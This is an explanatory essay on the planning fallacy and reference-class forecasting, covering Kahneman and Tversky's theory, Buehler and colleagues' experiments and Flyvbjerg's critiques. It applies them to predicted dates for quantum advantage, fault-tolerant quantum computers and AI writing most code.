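# The Planning Fallacy and Predicted Dates for Quantum Computers and AI

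## What is being predicted, and by whom

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects usually ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s, and their first examples included scientists and writers. It is an obvious possible explanation when a technology arrives later than its builders promised, and general-purpose quantum computers and artificial intelligence both have a long public record of promised dates.

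In November 2025, IBM predicted that its quantum computers would achieve "quantum advantage" by the end of 2026 and fault tolerance by 2029 (IBM, 2025). Quantum advantage is roughly a computation that ordinary computers cannot match, and a fault-tolerant machine corrects its errors as it runs. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve (Fortune, 2025).

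A predicted date can be missed for several reasons. The predictor may have fallen for the planning fallacy. A company may have chosen a date it knew would be hard to meet, to hurry its engineers or please its investors. A forecaster may have chosen a sensible date and had bad luck. People may also disagree about whether the predicted event has happened. A missed date alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and the planning fallacy does not explain why a technology arrives before anyone expected it.

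### A late project is not enough

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own schedules. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, defined the fallacy as being confident that a project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Their example is an academic who carries a full briefcase home every Friday, sure of finishing all the work in it, despite never having got past the first job or two on any earlier weekend. People commonly know that their past projects ran late. Students in a classroom survey told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished about two thirds of theirs later than expected.

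Without the knowledge condition, "planning fallacy" means little more than "late". British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a transcontinental railway reach the west coast by 1881. Workers drove the last spike four years late, after an economic depression and political changes. The promised date was certainly too early, but the delay alone doesn't show that the people who promised it committed the planning fallacy. That depends on what they believed in 1871 and what they knew about other railways. *Backward planning*, a later journal article on predicted completion times, uses a separate term, "underestimation bias", for the tendency simply to predict too short a time.

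Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of public works may deliberately quote optimistic dates to win approval. A date that nobody inside the project believes is not an error of judgment. Kahneman and Tversky allowed that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. They argued that this happens because planners reason from the details of the case in front of them (the inside view) and neglect how similar cases turned out (the outside view).

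It is therefore hard to prove the planning fallacy from a company's published schedule. Outsiders can see the schedule and the delay, but usually not what the engineers privately expected.

### Targets, forecasts and probabilities

IBM's 2029 date is a target because the company set it for its own work and can move money and people to meet it. A forecast states when something will probably happen, whoever does the work. *Timelines*, a chapter of an introductory book on quantum computing, forecasts that the first commercial applications will be within reach around 2035–2040, regardless of which company develops them.

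Some forecasters spread their probability over many dates instead of giving one. *Timelines* describes a 2023 survey in which the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, asked 37 experts how likely quantum computers were to threaten public-key cryptography within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. For the five-year window, 24 answered less than 1% and one answered more than 70%.

A probability is harder to prove wrong than a date. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2035 has not been proved wrong if it happens in 2038. Such forecasts can only be scored as a group. About half of the events should happen by their 50% dates, and if far fewer do, the forecaster tends to predict dates that are too early. A date given alone omits how likely the forecaster thinks it is. "By 2029" might be a date that a cautious company is 90% sure of meeting, or one that an ambitious company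 gives itself a one in five chance of meeting. The ambitious company should expect to miss four out of five such dates, so those misses would not show that it believed anything false.

The planning fallacy applies most directly to targets, because it is defined as ignoring the record of similar projects when predicting one's own. A forecast about a whole field may involve neither a project of the forecaster's own nor a record of similar ones. Kahneman and Tversky's example of a nearly unique problem was predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia, for which there is little record of similar cases to ignore. Buehler and colleagues also found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, which suggests that a detached forecaster should escape the bias.

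Few forecasters of quantum computing or AI are detached, though. Surveyed experts often work in the field, and outsiders borrow dates from company announcements. Amodei's remark about code has the form of a forecast because it covers everyone's code, but his company sells software that writes code. If forecasts like that tend to be too early, the planning fallacy may have come from the forecasters' own plans. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs its own evidence, which many late projects do not provide.

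A field also differs from a project in that it reaches a milestone as soon as any one team does. If five teams each have an independent 20% chance of success by 2030, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A forecast that some team will succeed by 2030 is then probably right, even though each team will probably miss that date. Real teams share suppliers and run into the same obstacles, so the gap between the field's chance and a single team's is smaller than in this example, but it rarely disappears.

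### What a quantum computer has to do

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and changes them through small operations called gates. For certain problems, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules, it can use methods that need vastly fewer steps than the best known methods for ordinary computers.

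The difficulty is error. *Timelines* gives a failure rate of 0.1% to 1% per gate for 2024 hardware, while a serious computation can use billions of gates. If each gate fails with probability *p*, the chance that *N* gates all work is (1 − *p*)^*N*. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a thousand gates all work about 37% of the time, and ten thousand all work about once in 22,000 tries.

Engineers expect to need error correction as well as better parts to close that gap. Error correction spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, which are the hardware units, to make the logical qubit more reliable than they are. The machine repeatedly measures some of the physical qubits in ways that reveal errors without disturbing the stored information, and an ordinary computer works out how to correct them, which is called decoding. At a hundred physical qubits per logical qubit, a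 machine with a million physical qubits has 10,000 logical ones. Error correction helps only if the physical qubits are fairly good to begin with, because otherwise the extra hardware adds more errors than it removes. A fault-tolerant quantum computer keeps correcting errors throughout a long computation and can handle errors in the correction steps too.

Developers count logical qubits in different ways. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine that ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms using a code of distance 2. A code's distance is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can go undetected. A code of distance *d* can reliably repair (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, so repairing even one error takes a distance of at least 3, and a distance-2 code can only detect it. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) reports four conditions that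 Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab have proposed for calling a logical qubit "scalable". A promise of a hundred logical qubits by some year therefore means little unless the company specifies how well they must work and for how long.

This is why so many forecasters prefer to ask when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a 2048-bit number. Shor's algorithm, a quantum method from 1994, would factor such a number efficiently on a large enough machine. *Timelines* calls breaking RSA-2048 the perfect benchmark because a machine either obtains the correct key or doesn't.

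The hardware needed to break RSA-2048 keeps changing, however. *Timelines* cites an estimate of roughly 20 million physical qubits running for about eight hours, using the error-correction methods of 2020. It also suggests that better methods could plausibly cut such requirements by a factor of 3 to 10. The date for breaking RSA-2048 can therefore move earlier without a bigger machine, and a forecast of qubit numbers can be right even if the matching forecast for code-breaking is wrong by years.

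As of December 2026 no machine is near that size. Quantinuum, which builds computers from trapped ions, has reported a fault-tolerant logical computation with decoding done as the machine ran, according to Ur Rehman (2026) in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*. Quantinuum also ran practical algorithms with the bank JPMorganChase, but the largest trial of one of them used 12 logical qubits, and the researchers did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The physicist Dominik Hangleiter (2026) writes in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that machines with 100 logical qubits are under construction. He estimates that code-breaking would require low thousands of logical qubits and billions of gates.

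### What an AI has to do

AI has no single yardstick like RSA-2048. Its predictions range from the very definite to the very loose.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme. Predictions about benchmarks usually give a score and a date, such as 80% by the end of next year, so anyone can look up whether a system reached the score in time. The score is a less clear guide to how the system will perform outside the test, because developers can train it on similar problems and the skill may not carry over to a job.

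Other predictions name a task, such as proving a particular theorem, driving across a city, or writing 90% of the code. These are closer to what people want to know, and some are as clear-cut as factoring a key, since a theorem either has a proof or doesn't. A share of code is much less clear, because it depends on whether tests and throwaway scripts count, and on how to treat a line that a person dictated and a machine typed.

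Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all tasks as well as people, is the most loosely defined target. The definition doesn't specify which people set the standard, whether physical work counts, or whether the AI must also be as cheap as a worker. Two experts can agree about every existing system and still give dates many years apart because they mean different achievements.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code shows that a prediction can be unclear even when it names a specific task. Seven months after he made it, press articles said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, charitably read the forecast as covering only Anthropic's code, and still doubted that it had come true in 2025. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading developers,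 which is still a narrower achievement than writing 90% of everyone's code. AI systems cannot yet do nearly everything that people do, so human-level AI is still something to forecast.

### One date, met and missed

IBM's other predicted date, the end of 2026 for quantum advantage, is now close. The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reveals New Quantum Processors, Software and Algorithm Advances* (2025) gives IBM's fuller prediction that the wider community would confirm the first cases of "verified quantum advantage" by then.

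There is a good case that IBM met its goal of quantum advantage. On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a computation on 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes and that leading classical methods could not finish in a feasible time (IBM, 2026). IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* defines quantum advantage as a computation beyond classical computing alone whose result can be rigorously validated, and this computation fits that definition. By November, Vellante's *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (2026) described the goal as "generally accepted as met".

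But the target also called for the wider community to confirm it. Hangleiter spent part of the past year asking quantum computing scientists whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, and was certain that nearly all would say yes. Fewer than half did. The poll was informal and was not about IBM's July experiment, so it is weak evidence that IBM failed. It does show a gap in the target, which did not define the wider community or specify how many of its members had to agree.

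Hangleiter thinks the doubters are wrong. His criteria require a quantum computer to solve a task specified in advance that no classical computer of the day can solve, with a lead over classical computers that grows with the size of the problem. He argues that a series of experiments, which Google began in 2019 with 53 qubits, has already met these criteria. Researchers later reproduced the 2019 result on classical computers, but not the results of the larger experiments that followed. If he is right, IBM's 2025 announcement set a deadline for something that had already happened. IBM can reply that the earlier teams never validated their hardest runs directly, because they judged them by extrapolating from easier ones.

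Quantum computers have not yet achieved "advantage" in the sense of usefulness, which is how a manager might read the word. Hangleiter calls the task in the quantum advantage experiments nearly useless. Vellante puts the impact on industry years away, and IBM has set a new target of demonstrating such impact by 2028.

Depending on the reading, IBM's prediction had already come true when IBM made it, came true five months early, or is about to fail. Anyone who chooses a reading after the event can find whatever bias they were looking for. Scoring a predicted date fairly requires agreeing beforehand on what counts as success and who decides.

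## Kahneman and Tversky's theory of why plans run late

Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report, published as a paper in 1979, is mostly about getting better forecasts from experts and has only a few paragraphs on the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky thought that experts' intuitions contained a lot of useful information but went wrong in predictable ways, so they wanted an analyst to question the expert and then correct the answer. They used late projects as an example because experts know that projects often run late but fail to use that knowledge in their forecasts.

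### Two kinds of information

Singular information is evidence about the case at hand, and distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional.

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, meaning evidence about the particular case, even when it is scanty and unreliable. They first called this the internal approach and later the inside view. A planner who takes the outside view, first called the external approach, asks how long similar projects usually take.

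People are more likely to neglect the outside view when a project seems unique, and Kahneman and Tversky thought that knowing a project in detail or being intensely involved in it could make it seem that way. Both apply to engineers who have spent five years on a machine. The wording of a question also affects whether people take the outside view. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop will probably add up the costs of its components. If asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget, the same expert is more likely to think of other products that went over budget.

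The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2021) argues in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that project managers learn from their own profession to see their projects as unique. The largest professional body in the field defines a project as an effort to create a "unique" product, service or result. Flyvbjerg cites research on computing projects in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than other managers. That fits the theory, but some of those projects may really have been unusual, and harder for that reason.

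### How a detailed plan hides delay

Builders finish on time only if no delivery comes late, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. Each of these problems is unlikely, but Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the chance of at least one of them may be substantial. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being on time. If delays are independent, the chance that all ten are on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it is about 12%.

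Delays are not always independent. A shortage of money, for example, can hold up several steps at once. When delays tend to occur together, a project is more likely to avoid them all than if they were independent. If the ten steps were always either all on time or all late, the chance of no delay would be 90%, the same as for a single step.

A plan can also be too short when the estimate for each step is reasonable. Suppose a project has ten steps, done one after another, and each takes one month if nothing goes wrong but has a one in ten chance of taking four. The most likely duration of each step is one month, so a planner who adds up the most likely durations gets ten months. But each step runs over by an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 months, so such projects take 13 months on average. The extra three months are easy to overlook because they don't belong to any particular step.

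People seem to have poor intuitions about chains like this. Kahneman and Tversky cited work by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, who offered people a choice of bets. Most preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, rather than on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%, so most people chose the slightly worse bet, apparently because a 90% chance on each draw seems safe.

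Planners know that things go wrong, and many add a margin. Kahneman and Tversky thought these margins were rarely big enough, because people adjust too little from whatever number they start with, an effect called anchoring. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes the classic experiment, in which people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. If a random number can shift estimates this much, a planned date should be a strong anchor, because people have good reason to take it seriously.

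Flyvbjerg's account of the Apollo moon program gives an example involving money instead of time. NASA's cost engineers estimated $10 billion. When their superiors objected that they had assumed "that everything's going to work", the engineers raised the estimate to $13 billion. The superiors then gave Congress an estimate of $20 billion, which Flyvbjerg considers the main reason that Apollo came in on budget. This is only one case, and he chose it because it ended well, but the engineers' own adjustment was much too small.

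### Five steps to a corrected estimate

Kahneman and Tversky's correction starts from a different mistake, which is making predictions as extreme as the impressions behind them. An editor who thinks a manuscript is more impressive than 95% of novels will probably predict sales in the top 5%. That would be right if impressions predicted sales perfectly, whereas if they had nothing to do with sales, the best guess for every manuscript would be the average. Impressions predict sales only partly, so the best prediction lies between the average and the editor's guess. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and it applies wherever predictions are uncertain.

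The procedure has five steps, with Kahneman and Tversky's book example in each:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases with known outcomes. Here it is other books of the same kind.
2. Estimate how the outcomes in that class vary, and their average. These books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The expert says 12,000.
4. Estimate *r*, the correlation between such predictions and their outcomes. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they line up perfectly. Without past records, the analyst can ask how often the expert would correctly pick the better seller of two books. If the answer is a proportion *p*, then 2*p* − 1 can serve as a rough value of *r*. This expert says 80%, which gives 0.6.
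5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average.

The formula for the last step is:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

For the book, that is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An expert might object that this procedure will hardly ever predict a runaway success. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. Missing the exceptional cases is usually better than making those mistakes, but it means that someone who uses the procedure on technologies will tend to miss the ones that arrive unusually early or unusually late.

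They also wanted to correct the ranges that experts give. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the right answer, it should miss 2% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cited, it typically missed more than 25% of the time. They proposed calculating the range from the reference class:

interval width = class width × √(1 − *r*²)

With *r* = 0.4, the range for one book is 92% as wide as the range for the whole class. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found it hard to accept that a correlation of 0.4 adds so little precision. Weather forecasters were an exception to the overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to practice, since forecasters predict the next day's temperature repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts a technology twenty years ahead gets almost no such practice.

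### A corrected date for an invented technology

Suppose an engineer feels that a new kind of machine is 6 years away, comparable technologies took 20 years on average from the same stage, and *r* is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 20 + 0.3 × (6 − 20) = 15.8 years. If a colleague argues for a different class of comparable technologies, which took 10 years on average, the estimate using that class is 10 + 0.3 × (6 − 10) = 8.8 years. Changing the class moves the estimate by 7 years, even though nobody has learned anything new about the machine.

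| Correlation *r* | Class average 20 years | Class average 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.6 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

At *r* = 0.3, the class average gets 70% of the weight and the engineer's judgment gets 30%. The engineer would have to change the 6-year guess by more than 23 years to move the answer by seven. The choice of class therefore largely determines the answer when forecasts are poor, but hardly matters when they are excellent. A 30-year range for the class would narrow only to 28.6 years for this machine.

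The same formula can make a date earlier. If the engineer had said 40 years and the class average was 20, the corrected estimate would be 26. The formula moves both high and low guesses toward the class average, so it only partly corrects a bias that planners share. Suppose projects in some class take 20 years on average, but their planners' guesses average only 10. The corrected estimates would average 17 years at *r* = 0.3 and 12 years at *r* = 0.8. The better the planners are at telling quick projects from slow ones, the more of their shared optimism remains. Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion of predicting the overrun instead of the total works better here, because adding the average overrun of 10 years to every guess removes the bias.

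A forecaster has to choose which reference class to use. For a book, Kahneman and Tversky considered other books by the same author, books on the same topic, and all hardcover novels. The widest class has the most data but may be too mixed for a fair comparison. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book may do better or worse than all of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes the same trade-off in forecasts of company sales.

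The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949. In a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), he wrote that a single event belongs to many reference classes, which give it different probabilities. This is a practical problem for an engineer who has to put one date in a plan. The paper nevertheless argues that it is not really a problem, and it may not be for someone who doesn't believe that each event has one true probability.

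Kahneman and Tversky thought some forecasts had no usable reference class. Their examples of essentially unique problems were the leukemia cure and the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. They thought experts had to rely on singular information alone for such questions. Both examples concern the future of a technology, a subject on which people now often recommend the outside view.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested a way to answer some long-range questions that have no past cases to consult. Suppose an expert is asked to predict England's share of the world market for personalized urban transport in 2000. The expert could start from England's current shares of the markets for many advanced technologies, estimate what those shares will be in 2000, and then judge how transport is likely to compare. This still takes a good deal of guesswork, because those outcomes also lie in the future.

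Kahneman and Tversky had tried the procedure enough to think it feasible, but wrote that it had "not been subjected to systematic evaluation". They offered it only as a suggestion for better practice.

### The curriculum project

In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a curriculum to teach judgment and decision making in Israeli high schools. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the account that Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) gave in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months they needed to get a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

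Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had taken to finish from the same stage. The expert said about 40% had given up, and he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

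Kahneman identifies the expert as Seymour Fox, a dean at the Hebrew University, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from his 2011 book. Fox's written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew how other teams had fared, but he had not connected that knowledge with his forecast until Kahneman asked. This is the planning fallacy in its strict sense. It is rarely seen so clearly, because people don't usually write down a prediction minutes before recalling the evidence against it.

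In every version of the story, the team expected to need about two years and took about eight, but other details differ. In the 1993 version, Fox's seven to ten years ran from the stage the team had reached. In 2011, Kahneman wrote that nobody was willing to invest "six more years", which makes more sense if the seven years ran from the start of a project. The 1993 version also describes a 40% failure rate as "an even chance of failure". Kahneman wrote in 2011 that nobody ever used the textbook, but according to a retelling of his 2003 version, schools rarely used the curriculum.

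The story is better evidence that people ignore what they know than that the outside view gives accurate dates. The project's eight years fell within Fox's estimate of seven to ten, but Kahneman called that accuracy "surely a fluke". Fox was working from memory, about teams he happened to know.

Kahneman gives two reasons for the delay. The team had extrapolated from its first two chapters, which were easier than the rest and which it wrote when enthusiasm was highest. Divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies also delayed the work. Even a careful list of steps would not have included the divorces. The outside view can allow for such problems even if nobody foresees them because, as Flyvbjerg points out, the time past projects took already includes the effects of whatever went wrong.

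The correction formula needs an average completion time, but the 40% of teams that gave up never had one. Averaging only the teams that finished makes the forecast too hopeful. An analyst could instead use the time by which half of all the teams had finished. If 60% ever finish, this is when five sixths of the finishers are done, probably late in the range of seven to ten years. A class of past technologies would present the same problem if some of them never arrived.

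### From dates to costs and benefits

Lovallo and Kahneman broadened the planning fallacy in a 2003 article for the *Harvard Business Review*. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), they used the term for a tendency to underestimate the costs, completion times and risks of a planned action and overestimate its benefits. They still attributed this tendency to the inside view.

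In one of their examples, new college students predicted, on average, that they would do better than 84% of their peers in the same major, which cannot be true of the average student. A second group answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores before making the prediction. This group's average prediction was 20% lower, although both groups already knew the scores. The second group was still overconfident, so the reminder removed only part of the error.

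The wider meaning has caused some confusion. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed calling it the "planning fallacy writ large", to separate it from the original idea about completion times. A company that delivers a machine on schedule but finds fewer uses for it than it promised has made the wider error but not the original one. Evidence that projects go over budget therefore does not necessarily show that they finish late.

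Flyvbjerg also thought that Lovallo and Kahneman had made planners look too innocent. In a published reply to their article, he pointed to the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started, and argued that their explanation applied mainly where political pressure was insignificant. He had taken the persistence of overruns as evidence against honest optimism, because experts should have learned from decades of them. Kahneman and Lovallo answered that people, including experts, often fail to learn from their own and others' mistakes.

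According to Flyvbjerg, he and Kahneman later agreed that both causes operate, and that deliberate distortion matters more when more money and power are at stake. A company raising billions for a quantum computer or an AI model has far more at stake than a student writing an essay.

### When to trust the outside view

In his essay *Planning Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, bluntly advises planners to ask how long similar projects took and ignore everything special about their own. He warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" and will not reflect the reasons this project should go faster, but he tells readers to accept it as true.

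He says the method works only if the task is broadly similar to a class of past projects. He recommends it for personal planning and some small organizations, but says it won't work for "messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport", which opened 16 months late. But Flyvbjerg, who developed the method for large public works, thinks it helps most with projects that an organization has never tried before.

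The disagreement is smaller for new technology. Flyvbjerg's typical project is new only to the people doing it. California had never built a high-speed railway, but other places had built dozens, so there was a record to consult. He accepts that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent. Nobody had built a large fault-tolerant quantum computer before the current attempts, so forecasters have a comparable record only if some other kind of project is a fair comparison.

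The economist Robin Hanson thinks forecasters of the far future should look for such comparisons anyway, instead of trying to picture what will happen. According to *Inside/Outside View*, Yudkowsky replied that this leads to "reference class tennis". Two people who disagree about a date can each choose a class that supports their own answer, and they cannot use the correction formula to determine who is right. In the example of the invented machine, switching classes changed the forecast by seven years.

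## Experiments on how people predict their own completion times

When Buehler and colleagues set out to test Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of late projects, they found little earlier research on the subject. They ran five studies in which undergraduates predicted when they, or another student, would finish a real task.

### Theses and everyday tasks

The first study involved 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honors theses. An interviewer telephoned them and asked them to predict when they would hand in the thesis, giving a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible. The best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the students took an average of 55.5 days. The second average excludes four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

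The students' worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and slightly fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date. Students who had really imagined everything going wrong should finish by that date almost every time.

Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. They could tell whether their thesis would be relatively quick or slow, but about 70% of them predicted too early a date. Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula would leave much of that shared optimism uncorrected.

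The second study used more ordinary tasks than a thesis. Each of 104 students named a piece of school work and some other task, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, that they meant to finish within a week. On average, they predicted 5.8 days for the school work and took 10.7, and they predicted 5.0 days for the other tasks and took 9.2. To test whether students gave hopeful dates to impress the interviewer, the researchers told half of them that the study would check their predictions against what happened. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest.

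The students also expected to meet the dates they predicted. On average, they were 74% sure of finishing their school work on time, but they finished 37% of it on time.

Sixty-two of the students had an outside deadline for their school work, 12.9 days away on average. They predicted they would finish in 5.9 days on average but took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% met their own prediction. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), while their predictions hardly followed the deadlines at all. The lecturer's deadline was a better guide to when a student would finish than the student's own prediction.

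### Thinking aloud

The third study looked at how people arrive at such dates. Each of 78 students, alone with a tape recorder, spoke every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Of these thoughts, 71% were about plans for the work, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past projects, mostly successes. The students were 84% sure of their dates on average, but only 44% met them. Those who finished took 7.1 days instead of the 6.0 they had expected.

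This is how people taking the inside view would be expected to talk. But the recordings don't capture everything people take into account. The students' predictions followed their deadlines very closely, yet only 15% of what they said was about deadlines. If they could use a deadline without mentioning it, they might also have used their past experience that way. Students who did talk about the past were no more likely to finish on time, but there were too few of them for a good test.

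The researchers then asked the students to explain why one of their own earlier projects had run late, and why a friend's had. Students gave causes for their own delays that were more temporary and more specific to the one project than those they gave for their friends' delays. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames a wasted weekend on visiting in-laws. If the in-laws are away this weekend, last weekend seems irrelevant. An engineer who blames a missed date on one bad supplier has a similar reason not to change the next date. But the students chose which delays to describe, and some may have chosen delays that really were exceptional.

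### Less biased, but no more accurate

If people neglect the past, reminding them of it should help them predict more accurately. In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer secretly recorded when they finished. One group just predicted a date. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern, and described a plausible way that could happen.

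Students in the second group, who were reminded of their past completion times, were almost as over-optimistic as the first group, who had no reminder. They reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but predicted that they would finish this assignment much earlier than that. Only the third group, who had to connect the past with the present task, showed no bias. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished by their predicted date, compared with 29% of the first group.

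Their predictions were no more accurate, though. The average error, early or late, was 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 in the first. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled out those of the students who were still too optimistic. The same thing had happened with the theses. The worst-case dates were much less biased than the best estimates, but their average error was 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates.

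This can happen when a few projects run very late. Suppose four projects finish 5 days late and a fifth finishes 90 days late, so the average delay is 22 days. Adding 22 days to every prediction brings the average error to zero. But the first four predictions are now 17 days too late and the fifth is still 68 days too early, so the average size of the error rises from 22 days to about 27. The thesis predictions followed roughly this pattern, with a cluster that were nearly right, a long tail that were much too early, and almost none that were too late. Someone who adds ten years to every forecast of a new technology may likewise be right on average but no better at predicting when a particular machine will arrive.

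Basing their predictions strictly on past behavior would not have helped the students either. They said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, which would have meant taking 5.7 days when they had one week and 12.7 when they had two. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1 days. Their optimistic predictions of 3.9 and 7.9 days were closer on average than a literal outside view would have been.

Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked people how late they had finished past projects compared with their own predictions rather than with deadlines. In two studies with 322 participants, people who knew they tended to run late were no less optimistic about their current project. In four more studies, with 1,425 participants, she led people step by step through a comparison with their own past projects, which reduced the bias in three of the four.

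### Predictions about other people

For the last of their studies, Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 new students as observers. Each observer predicted when one student from the tutorial experiment's no-reminder group would finish. All the observers saw their student's deadline and the date the student had predicted. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw the student's account of past assignments, and some saw both.

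| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 too early | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 too early | 2.0 |
| Students who linked past work to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.1 too early | 1.9 |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 1.7 too late | 2.7 |

The observers erred in the opposite direction from the students, and by slightly more, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

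Part of the observers' pessimism came from the students' past records, which pointed to a finish close to the deadline, but this time the students were quicker than usual. Nearly half of the observers mentioned this history, compared with only 2% of the students. Observers who saw only the student's plans also predicted too late a date, 8.0 days on average. More than half of them mentioned things that might go wrong, compared with a tenth of the students.

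Buehler and colleagues thought observers could be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. If a student took longer than usual, an observer relying on the past should predict too early a date. An outsider's bias therefore depends on how the present case compares with past ones. A forecaster who has no stake in quantum computing, and who notes how slowly earlier technologies arrived, may well avoid the builders' optimism, but will still predict too late a date if quantum computers arrive more quickly than most technologies did.

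### Hope and money

People may predict early dates because they want to finish early. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) found that people who expected a tax refund were more over-optimistic about when they would file their returns than people who expected none. A refund gives people a reason to file early, but people who expect one may also differ from other taxpayers in ways that affect their predictions.

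Randomly assigning who is offered money gives a cleaner test. MacDonald (1995), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, had people solve two timed rounds of anagrams and then predict how long a third would take. Some could win a prize for finishing quickly, some for predicting accurately, some for both, and some for neither. In the first of two experiments, the prize for accuracy increased the optimistic bias, mainly because people took longer over the anagrams, but this did not happen again in the second. In the second experiment, the prize for speed led people to predict shorter times, but they also worked faster.

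Judging by the reasons they gave, people offered a prize for accuracy tended to average their earlier times, while those offered a prize for speed tended to dismiss their earlier times and expect to improve. Wishful thinking may therefore be one reason people take the inside view, rather than a separate cause of optimism. A company that has raised money on the promise of an early date has a similar motive to dismiss its past delays, although it also has a motive to work faster.

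### Faulty memory

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed that people do consult the past but remember it wrongly. If people recall earlier tasks as shorter than they were, they will underestimate the next one even if they take the outside view. Strictly speaking, this would not be the planning fallacy, because they would not know that the earlier tasks had taken so long.

König, Wirz and colleagues describe some evidence for this idea in *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration*. In a 2008 experiment by Roy and colleagues, people counted stacks of 500 sheets of paper. Telling them how long they had taken the first time made their next predictions less biased.

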